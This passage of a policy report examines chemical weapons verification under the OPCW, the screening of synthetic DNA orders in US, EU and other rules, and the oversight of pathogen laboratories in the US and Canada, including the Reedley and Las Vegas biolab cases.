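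Random visits to declared plants will not find an undeclared one, so the treaty also lets any member state demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member state. The accused government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. But no state has ever requested one. The most likely reason is that a public accusation damages relations and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. When Benin, Chad and Mauritania raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan in 2025, they used a milder procedure, asking Sudan for clarification. The OPCW cannot open a case on its own initiative, so a challenge inspection requires a government willing to take the political risk.

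### What Syria concealed

Under OPCW verification, member states have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Member states have also destroyed or converted 97 production facilities in 14 countries. We cannot know how many of these weapons armies would have used, but nobody can steal or fire them now. The treaty was less effective when a government lied about its weapons.

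Syria joined the convention in 2013. By January 2016, inspectors had verified the destruction of everything it had declared, including more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but the OPCW was never able to confirm that the declaration was complete. It later documented many chemical attacks in the country and identified the Syrian armed forces as the perpetrators of several. Some of the attacks used chlorine, which is used worldwide to disinfect drinking water and is not on any of the schedules. Inspecting listed chemicals would not have prevented the chlorine attacks, though they were clearly illegal under the purpose rule.

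Inspectors could investigate freely only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. During several missions in 2025 they visited 19 sites, 15 of which Syria had never declared, and concluded that it should have declared at least two further locations. In March 2026 the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported a visit to a place that held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. For more than a decade the inspectors had good reason to think the declaration was false, but they could not find what was missing while the government was hiding it.

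The penalty came late and was mild. In April 2021, more than seven years after Syria joined the organisation, member states suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. They restored its voting rights in July 2026, by which time a different government was in power (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

A shortage of money now also hinders the OPCW. Most of its work in Syria depends on voluntary contributions, and members pay their regular dues so late that it used up its reserve fund in October 2025. The United States has since halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

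### Reaching small groups through national law

The most serious chemical attack by a private group came before the convention took effect. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The group had made the sarin in its own plant and had used it nine months earlier to kill several people in the city of Matsumoto. Japan had signed the convention in 1993 but had not yet ratified it, and no Japanese law specifically prohibited making sarin. Parliament passed one about a month after the subway attack.

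OPCW inspectors probably would not have stopped Aum even if the treaty had already applied. The group would not have declared its plant, so the plant could not have been selected for a routine inspection, and a challenge inspection would have required a foreign government to suspect it. A domestic ban would have been more useful. Police found sarin residues near the group's compound in late 1994, and if making sarin had itself been a crime, they would have had stronger grounds to search the compound before the subway attack.

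The convention binds governments, so it requires each member to pass laws that extend its bans to everyone in its territory, including companies, and let officials collect information from industry. The British rules on reporting and licensing toxic chemicals come from such a law. UN Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also requires states to keep chemical weapons away from private groups, including through border controls. The OPCW trains customs officers and helps governments draft laws, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons*, but it has no police powers.

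Many governments have not passed all the laws that the convention requires. In November 2025, 131 member states had comprehensive laws, and the other 62, almost a third, had partial laws or none, according to the OPCW. Only three states had completed theirs in the previous year. At that pace, the rest would need about two decades. Until then, a group preparing a chemical attack in one of those countries might not be breaking any of the laws that the convention requires, because the country may not have passed them.

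## What does screening of synthetic DNA orders achieve?

A laboratory that needs a particular gene can order it online. The order specifies a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, and the seller builds the molecule and posts it. Researchers use these molecules to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. Roughly 200 sellers worldwide make gene-length strands, and up to five times as many make short ones, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wrote this analysis for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

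A DNA seller learns more from an order than a chemical seller does. A farmer and a bomb-maker may order the same fertiliser, but a DNA seller can compare the ordered sequence with the genomes of known pathogens. Vaynman and Volpe placed biotechnology among the fields where harmful and harmless uses are hardest to tell apart, but DNA orders are a partial exception.

### What sellers check

Screening has three parts. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins and flags any sequence of concern, a stretch of genetic code that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. People who develop vaccines and tests also need parts of dangerous viruses, so a match does not prove bad intent. The seller therefore also checks the customer's institution, published research and sanctions lists. Finally, the seller records the order and the checks.

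Refusing an order denies the buyer DNA from that company. Reporting the order to the police allows monitoring, and the prospect of a report may deter some buyers. Keeping records allows tracing. Without them, investigators who found misused DNA would have little to connect it with the company that made it.

### Twenty years of voluntary checks

Companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to screen, then tried out software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents. These are pathogens and toxins on a US list, and anyone holding them must register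 with the federal government. The software did not send orders to an outside database, so customers' designs stayed confidential.

Many of today's proposals date from that period. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church suggested screening every order, licensing synthesis machines, and setting up a clearinghouse to investigate suspicious matches and alert the police. Two years later, a journalist from *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of the smallpox genome, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a house in London. The story led to calls for regulation.

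Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to prevent misuse and to gain a say in any future rules. A 2004 law had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA makers feared that an ordinary order might involve them in a felony. The consortium agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five companies founded its successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in November 2009. Members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

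The US government chose voluntary guidance over mandatory screening. In December 2006 a federal advisory board had recommended mandatory screening standards and a rule that researchers with federal money buy only from sellers who met them. Officials who studied the report preferred guidance, which they could update quickly and which required no regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2010 for sellers of double-stranded DNA. A 2023 revision, also voluntary, addressed customers, resellers and makers of synthesis machines as well. It recommended that everyone who passes on sequences of concern keep records of the transfer, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from HHS's emergency preparedness office (ASPR).

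The consortium estimated in 2017 that its members had 80% of the world's commercial capacity for gene synthesis, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Capacity is the wrong measure of how well screening stops a buyer, who needs only one seller that doesn't screen. A few large companies can hold most of the capacity while many small ones don't screen. The figure may also understate screening, because some companies outside the consortium check their orders too.

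### Private costs and public benefits

Voluntary screening stalled mainly because sellers bear the cost while the benefit, a lower risk of a pandemic, goes to everyone. Sellers also consider the risk small. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and a company that supplied an attacker might never be identified. A seller who skips the checks can therefore charge less than careful competitors without much fear of blame.

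Falling DNA prices were already affecting screening in 2009, as the wages of human reviewers took up a growing share of revenue. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed dropping human review and relying on automatic comparison with a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already screened better, and the manufacturers withdrew the plan within months, according to Epstein and colleagues.

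Checking sequences is now cheap, and some of the software is free. Checking customers costs more. In a study that IFP cites, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a human check costs 7% to 20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%. Costs could fall further if researchers could prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with every seller.

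Cheaper checks will persuade some companies to screen, but a seller who expects no benefit has little reason to pay for screening at any price, so IFP wants governments to require it. Many companies agree, since a rule for everyone would stop careless competitors from undercutting them. Large companies may have another motive. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that mandatory screening could favour established firms, which can more easily afford to comply. They think public standards and a competitive market in screening services would help smaller sellers.

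Sellers also need to know which sequences to flag. They delay harmless orders and lose customers if they flag too many, and may break a future law if they flag too few. By June 2026 no government had published a standard that specified this in enough detail, so companies used different databases. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, an industry-backed group, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk to give regulators a starting point.

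The case for a mandate depends on the value of preventing the pandemics it might stop. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. If both figures have the same basis, the yearly cost would be about £60 million and the benefit about £210 million. The costs are fairly easy to estimate because companies already screen. The benefits are harder to estimate because they depend on how likely a man-made pandemic is and how often screening would stop one, and there have been no attacks with synthetic DNA to base either number on.

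For the same reason, outcome data cannot settle whether screening works, so researchers can only test the checks themselves. In these tests, screening has been uneven, even among companies that claim to do it. AI-designed sequences are also harder to catch with checks that rely on lists of known threats.

### Rules tied to research money

The White House adopted the advisory board's idea about federal money in April 2024, more than 17 years after the board proposed it. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required anyone who received federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from companies that screened. Sellers who wanted grant-funded business had to comply, so the government could use its position as a large customer instead of regulating them directly.

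The framework required sellers to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides from April 2025, and sequences of 50 or more from October 2026, when a broader definition of danger would also apply (*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*). Sellers could choose their own software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025)). Proving compliance was easy. A maker of DNA synthesis machines, for example, could post a statement on its website or send one to the customer and the funding agency (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024)).

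Even this light rule had some effect abroad. A German company told IFP's analysts that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This is only one company's account, but it shows how a funding rule can give sellers a commercial reason to screen, since screening let this one keep customers it would otherwise have lost.

The framework grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. The deadline of 3 August passed without a new text. The National Institutes of Health said it would follow the 2024 version, while other organisations stopped implementing it, according to the Arms Control Association. In a June 2026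 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff complained that more than 400 days had passed and asked when the replacement would appear (Ossoff 2026).

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. Like the framework, the policy applies to researchers with federal life sciences funding, but unlike the framework, it does not rely on sellers' own word that they comply.

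The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening services and the sellers. Sellers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screening service that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend on the seller's willingness. Epstein and colleagues note that companies find reporting difficult because they need their customers' trust.

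The penalties fall on the buyer. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise purchases, which shifts some of the enforcement work to their administrators.

Biologists have welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang 王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers and found some of the key wording vague. NTI points out that NIST's duties depend on available funding, and that a future administration could revise the policy.

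The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who account for an estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens. Companies that also sell to buyers covered by the policy may screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward. Those that sell only to private customers have the same weak incentive to screen as before.

### Bills that would cover every seller

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a US Senate bill, would close most of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to anyone who makes or sells synthesis machines to them, including resellers. It would apply regardless of where the seller is located or where the buyer's money comes from.

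The Department of Commerce would have one year to write the rules. Sellers would have to check every order against an official list of sequences of concern, and verify who their customers are and whether they have a legitimate purpose. The department would also set up a way for sellers to share information about potentially dangerous orders while protecting customers' privacy. It could use a fast procedure to add sequences to the list provisionally, and would have to review the rules at least every two years.

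Auditors would check sellers' work and test them with simulated attacks at random intervals. A seller who failed would have a grace period to fix the problem, after which it could lose its approved status. The Attorney General could also sue, with penalties of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Unlike the November policy, the bill sets no minimum period for keeping records, though auditors would find it hard to do their job without them.

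Several provisions would limit the burden on lawful research. Sellers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record, and the rules would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The department would also help sellers with ambiguous results. Every year it would tell Congress how many sellers it had verified, and researchers could use that count to estimate coverage.

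Congress had not passed S. 3741 by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the bill's sponsors to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and extend it to American companies' sales to foreign customers. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, so NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Earlier DNA screening bills, from 2023 and 2024, were introduced but went no further. S. 3741 has more support from industry than those bills did, and AI executives and scientists called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June 2026.

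Other governments are at different stages. The table draws on the Senate bill, NTI and Mehta and Hopkins.

| Measure | Status | Who must screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued November 2026; full effect October 2027 | Sellers who want federally funded customers | Buyers can lose federal funding for up to five years |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Introduced January 2026; not passed | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Audits, random tests, penalties up to $750,000 |
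| EU Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states, fines up to 5% of global yearly revenue |
| UK screening guidance | Published October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | None |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Stalled in parliament | Private sellers, under rules that a regulator would write | Not yet settled |

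The European fines could be much larger than the American ones. A fine of 5% of global annual revenue exceeds the $750,000 maximum in S. 3741 for any company with revenue above $15 million. A large company might treat the American penalty as an ordinary business expense, though it would also risk losing its approved status.

Screening is only a small part of the European and New Zealand proposals, so disputes about other parts can delay it. New Zealand's bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The EU Biotech Act is mostly deregulation. The UK has no binding rule, but according to IFP, its government named mandatory screening a priority in 2025.

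American rules may affect more orders than these differences suggest. Buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen, and many would probably apply the same checks at home. The estimate depends on sellers screening some customers voluntarily, where no law requires it.

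### How many sellers have to screen?

Screening can deter some buyers even if not every company does it. Any order could lead to a report and a visit from the police, so a buyer may not get many attempts. A buyer who cannot tell which companies screen takes that risk with every order, and some will decide not to try. IFP therefore rejects what it calls the weakest-link view, that a single careless seller can make all the others' screening useless. That view would hold if buyers faced no consequences when an order was refused.

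IFP compares DNA screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars in the 1980s and 1990s. Thieves could not see which cars had one. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars carried it. When thieves took a car that had one, the signal led police to them and often to a whole criminal operation.

The comparison with transmitters in cars supports the case for deterrence but makes it look easier to achieve for DNA than it would be. A professional thief steals many cars, so even a small chance of being caught each time adds up to a serious risk of arrest, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need only a few orders. A transmitter also leads police directly to the thief, while a suspicious DNA order leads them to the buyer only if the seller notices and reports it and the police follow up.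 IFP's own model implies that DNA screening needs far more than 2% coverage.

Sentinel Bio built that model in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist. It follows an intelligent attacker who tries to buy gene-length DNA by mail, and assigns a probability to each step:

1. Before placing any order, the attacker may give up out of fear or be caught by the police.
2. The attacker chooses a seller. The purchase succeeds if the attacker identifies a seller who does not screen, happens upon one by chance, or picks a seller whose screening fails.
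3. If the seller catches the order, it may report the attacker to the police.
4. An attacker who is neither arrested nor discouraged can try again.

The analysts varied the share of companies that screen, how well they screen, the strength of deterrence and the chance of arrest. When few companies screened, adding more made little difference. Going from 10% to 20%, for example, barely reduced the attacker's chances, because most companies would still fill the order. Above 50% to 60%, the risk fell much faster, because an attacker was more likely to run into a company that screened and each new attempt brought another chance of arrest.

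IFP therefore proposes that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. The model shows no sudden change at 80%. IFP thinks 75% would be much safer than 30%, and acknowledges that some risk would remain even at 90%. It also wants 90% of sellers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, because wide coverage is of little use if the checks fail.

How much screening achieves depends heavily on attackers not knowing which sellers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of those sellers, since this would help attackers avoid them. But CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that HHS will keep a public list of approved suppliers under the November policy, because researchers with federal money need to know where they may buy. Companies not on the list may still screen, so attackers will still be somewhat uncertain. A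 law that covered every seller would reduce the conflict between secrecy and informing researchers, because an attacker would have to assume that any company in the country might check.

Police work matters as much as secrecy. If reports go unread, as some notices about drug precursors have, a refused buyer can try again and the weakest-link view becomes more accurate. That view is also more accurate for attackers who do not fear arrest. The model makes these conditions explicit, but nobody can estimate the probabilities from past attacks, so experts have to judge where the curve steepens. IFP describes the steps and the overall result but does not publish the values it used, though it offers the model on request.

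IFP's conclusion is also narrower than the headline figure may suggest, because it covers only gene-length DNA sold by mail. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a November 2026 update from Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote that technical advances had made screening at that length insufficient on its own. They still support the 2030 targets, but they are working on checks for shorter strands and say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less effective. Extending the checks to short strands would involve many more companies, and sellers can tell less from a short strand about what the customer is making.

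### When the buyer owns the machine

A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that makes DNA or RNA in the customer's own laboratory. Chemical versions have existed since the 1980s, and newer ones that use enzymes can make longer strands. Researchers like these machines because they do not have to wait for a delivery. The concern for regulators is that each machine turns a buyer of DNA into a producer. The company that sold it does not see an order for every piece of DNA, so if it checks the customer only at the time of sale, all later use is unsupervised.

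One response is to build screening into the synthesis machines. The 2023 guidance recommended that manufacturers screen sequences before their machines make them, and the 2024 framework covered sales of the machines. Under the November policy, new machines for buyers with federal funding must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, and may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified, according to NTI. IFP believes that modern cryptography makes screening possible even on offline machines.

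Built-in checks could preserve some of the advantages of having few producers, because a manufacturer can put the same control in every machine it sells, whereas officials could not visit every laboratory that owns one. But the control has to keep working for years, even if the machine's owner wants to remove it. The Arms Control Association therefore supports tamper-resistant designs, security certification before a machine goes on sale and a central record of what machines produce. It also wants owners to report every resale to the government, because a check on the first buyer does not cover the second.

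Machines already in use are harder to deal with. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the November policy applies only to new ones. Wang reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. Outside federally funded research, American law still does little beyond restricting exports of certain machines. S. 3741 would require manufacturers and resellers to screen and leave the details to the Department of Commerce.

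Few machines are in use so far, so this is a good time to add controls. Building controls into a new design costs far less than changing thousands of machines that laboratories already own. Yet in November 2026, Monrad and colleagues knew of nobody working full-time on the problem.

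## What do registers of pathogen laboratories catch and miss?

Universities, hospitals and government institutes keep living samples of dangerous pathogens, and someone with access to them does not need to order synthetic DNA. Governments therefore also control who may hold pathogens. The United States registers laboratories that work with pathogens on a short list, while Canada licenses anyone who works with a pathogen above a certain level of risk.

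### How the American register works

The American register began as a control on shipments. In 1996 Congress, worried about how easily people could obtain disease agents, ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to list the most dangerous ones and set rules for transferring them, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. Laboratories that never shipped the listed agents did not have to register. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred certain people from handling the listed agents, and a 2002 law that required laboratories to register if they possessed any.

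The FBI later concluded that the letters came from an Army laboratory scientist whose job included work on anthrax. He died in 2008, before any trial. If the FBI was right, the new register would have listed the sender as an authorised user.

The health and agriculture departments now run the register jointly as the Federal Select Agent Program, whose 2024 annual report describes each step of registration. The list covers pathogens and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or crops. An institution that wants to hold any of them applies with details of its buildings, the agents, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It must also write plans for security, safe handling and emergencies. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the institution normally has to renew every three years.

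This registration is a form of licensing, and an institution also needs permission for most later changes, such as adding a room or starting a new line of research. In 2024 the programme approved 960 of these changes, about four per institution, and 231 transfers of select agents.

Everyone with access also needs clearance from the FBI, which searches its records for anything that bars a person by law, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country. Clearance lasts three years, and 8,902 people held it at the end of 2024. During that year the programme granted 4,210 approvals and rejected 18 people, four of whom appealed without success. Because the check covers only existing records, it would miss a person who has never been caught or who becomes dangerous later.

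The programme had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024, of which 36% were academic and 42% were federal, state or local government bodies. Inspectors, who may arrive unannounced, made 196 visits that year, or 85 for every 100 institutions. This is a far higher rate than chemical weapons inspectors manage, and it is possible because the short list keeps the number of institutions low.

### What laboratories report

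Laboratories, registered or not, must immediately report every theft, loss or release of a select agent. A release includes any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needle injury. In 2024 the programme received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. One institution later found its missing material. The other eight losses resulted from poor records, for example when staff used up or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. None of the releases made anyone ill.

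Most of the exposures happened in unregistered laboratories, which reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people (93%) who received medical checks or treatment. Many of these laboratories test samples from patients without knowing what is in them, so staff may handle a select agent at an ordinary bench before anyone identifies it. The difference therefore doesn't prove that registration makes laboratories safer.

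A duty to report can cover laboratories that are not on the register. An unregistered laboratory that identifies a select agent must tell the programme, and register if it wants to keep the sample. Registered and unregistered laboratories together made 1,484 such reports in 2024.

### Lapses at government laboratories

Some of the worst failures happened at government laboratories. In 2014 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the register, failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly before sending them to laboratories with fewer safeguards. More than 80 scientists may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In the months that followed, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclosed that staff had found decades-old smallpox vials in a storage closet, and an Army laboratory mistakenly sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories, according to The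 Express Tribune.

The anthrax samples left secure laboratories because the senders believed the bacteria were dead, and dead bacteria do not count as select agents. No inventory listed the smallpox vials. The register depends on institutions knowing what they hold and send, and in all three cases they did not know.

CDC and the agriculture department have since proposed a separate form for select agents that people discover unexpectedly, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. Laboratories have been reporting these finds on the form for thefts, losses and releases.

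GAO found that information about accidents often did not reach senior officials. In July 2014 it reported that no federal body was responsible for overall oversight of high-containment laboratories, which are built to keep dangerous microbes inside. It called the existing oversight fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) then examined eight departments and 15 of their agencies. Senior officials at five of the departments did not routinely see inspection results, and those at four did not routinely see accident reports, usually because no rule required it.

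In another audit that year, GAO could not determine how many times laboratories had failed to kill pathogens completely between 2003 and 2015. Without a total, officials could not tell whether the anthrax shipments were rare mistakes or part of a pattern.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) examined the register itself. The two agencies that ran it belonged to departments with their own laboratories, which created a conflict of interest. On at least three occasions, agriculture department staff led investigations of their own department's laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs*. The programme had also never formally assessed which activities were the most dangerous, so its inspectors may have spent their time on less dangerous ones.

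The programme has since carried out all 11 of GAO's recommendations. CDC now leads inspections of the laboratories run by the agriculture department's inspection service, and vice versa. Officials also schedule visits using scores based on an institution's size, the agents it holds and its past violations. These reforms are sensible, but GAO tracked whether the programme had changed its procedures, not whether accidents became rarer. Britain separates running laboratories from inspecting them more completely, by leaving inspections to an independent health and safety agency.

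### The cost to research

Close supervision slows research. The programme took until 2024 to approve one institution that had applied in 2019. *Pathogen Security* describes a more serious concern, that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures to biological attacks and so leave society more vulnerable to them. Casadevall and Relman raised this concern after the rules took effect.

Dias and colleagues (2010), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. The field as a whole grew after 2002, judging by the number of papers, the number of researchers publishing and the arrival of new authors. But the number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Overall, the team estimated that select agent research became roughly two to five times as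 expensive, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*.

After the anthrax letters, the government changed the rules and also greatly increased spending on defence against biological attacks. Some of the money went into buildings, equipment and drug development, which yield few papers. Papers per dollar would probably have fallen for a while even without the register, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much of the fall the register caused.

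Defenders of the rules can also reply that a count of papers leaves out safety. According to the programme, no worker in a registered laboratory has died from work with select agents since 2003, and no such work is known to have made anyone in the general public ill. This is a good record, but such deaths were probably rare before 2003 too, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

The number of registered institutions has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 institutions withdrew between then and the end of 2024. The decline would be a loss if laboratories gave up useful work to avoid the paperwork, but it also leaves fewer places from which a pathogen could escape or be stolen. The three institutions that left in 2024 told the programme they no longer needed select agents.

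### Canada's licences

The American list is short partly because it was drawn up with terrorism in mind. Canada and Britain introduced their rules after laboratory accidents, and both regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens, according to GAO.

Justice Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) sorts human pathogens by the danger they pose to individuals and to the public:

| Group | Likely to cause serious disease? | Treatment and prevention | Risk of spread |
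|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Group 2 | Able to, but unlikely | Available | Low |
| Risk Group 3 | Yes | Usually available | Low |
| Risk Group 4 | Yes | Usually not available | High |

Anyone who knowingly possesses, produces, stores or uses a pathogen from any of these groups needs a licence, with a few exceptions. This applies to private individuals and companies as well as universities, and to pathogens that no official has listed, as long as they fit the description of a group. Like the purpose rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Canadian law can therefore cover something new without an amendment. The American list has to be amended first. It also covers synthetic DNA only when the sequence is complete enough to produce a listed virus or toxin, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, and leaves out the shorter sequences of concern that S. 3741 would make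 sellers check.

A broad rule can be unfair to people who do not know it applies to them. Under amendments that took effect in March 2026, Canada's health minister must publish an online registry of dangerous toxins, which may also list pathogens by risk group. If a change to the registry makes someone's stock illegal, they have 30 days to get a licence, transfer the stock or dispose of it. Courts can convict a person over a listed pathogen only if they had reasonable access to the registry.

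The Act also tries to make honest reporting less risky, because the authorities learn about most accidents from the people who caused them. Licence holders must tell the minister without delay about accidental releases, possible infections and missing samples. Prosecutors generally cannot use these reports against them in criminal cases, unless the holder lied or behaved recklessly.

Broad licensing creates far more paperwork. In March 2019 Canada had 986 active licences, of which 916 were for Risk Group 2 and only two for Risk Group 4, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's annual biosecurity report (PHAC 2019). The United States has almost nine times as many people, so at the same rate it would need about 8,600 licences, compared with its 230 select agent registrations. If inspectors visited licence holders as often as they now visit select agent laboratories, they would carry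 out about 7,300 inspections a year.

Canada keeps oversight manageable by requiring less of low-risk laboratories. According to Justice Canada, a licence lasts one year for Risk Group 4 pathogens, three years for most Risk Group 3 pathogens and longer for Risk Group 2. Security clearances are also much rarer than in the American programme, with 439 active in 2019.

### Laboratories that never applied

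In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a building code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with thousands of vials, many of them unlabelled, and about 1,000 mice. Harper alerted the FBI, which closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property, according to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a 2023 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was wanted in Canada and living under a false name, so he had good reason to avoid applying for any licence or registration.

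The select agent rules probably did not cover most of what the laboratory held. It had many bacteria, viruses and parasites that cause human disease, but none of those named in the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026) is on the select agent list. Officials reported a refrigerator labelled "Ebola", which is on the list, but CDC did not test the samples. Han reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the House committee complained that the lack of testing made it impossible to assess the danger. CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek.

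Under Canadian law, holding most of these pathogens without a licence would have been an offence. American law has a narrower offence, which covers both listed and unlisted pathogens. According to the National Academies, a person can be imprisoned for up to ten years for possessing a biological agent of a type or quantity not reasonably justified by research, protection or another peaceful purpose. But prosecutors have to prove that there was no such purpose, which would probably be difficult against someone who runs a business selling medical tests.

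In May 2026 a jury found Zhu guilty on 12 counts for fraudulently selling more than a million COVID-19 tests and lying to the FDA. None of the charges concerned the pathogens, according to Mid Valley Times' *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (2026). Local government had to clear the building under a decades-old city ordinance, at a cost of $350,000.

The second case came to light on 31 January 2026, when police and the FBI began searching two houses in Las Vegas. Someone had moved material to the city from California, and then between addresses there in late 2023, according to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a briefing from southern Nevada's counter-terrorism centre (SNCTC). Police arrested a property manager for discharging hazardous waste. A company linked to Zhu owned one of the houses, but his lawyer denies that he was involved in any laboratory there.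 The briefing lists a "lack of legislation / clear authority to regulate or investigate" among the lessons of the case.

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (thecounterfactual newsletter, 2026) reports that the authorities had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023 but found the laboratory only after a separate tip. The two cases are weak evidence that materials for biological weapons are already circulating in the United States, though the newsletter treats them as proof. Investigators had tested only 15 of the 1,266 samples from Las Vegas by the time of the briefing, which mentions no finding except influenza. The untested samples could contain something worse, but nobody has shown that either laboratory was trying to make a weapon.

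Local rules have changed more than federal ones. The city of Fresno and Fresno County now regulate private laboratories that handle infectious material. Representative Jim Costa, whose district includes Reedley, introduced a bill in 2024 to strengthen federal oversight and help officials find and close illegal laboratories. The bill stalled in committee, and a new version from October 2025 had made no progress by May 2026.

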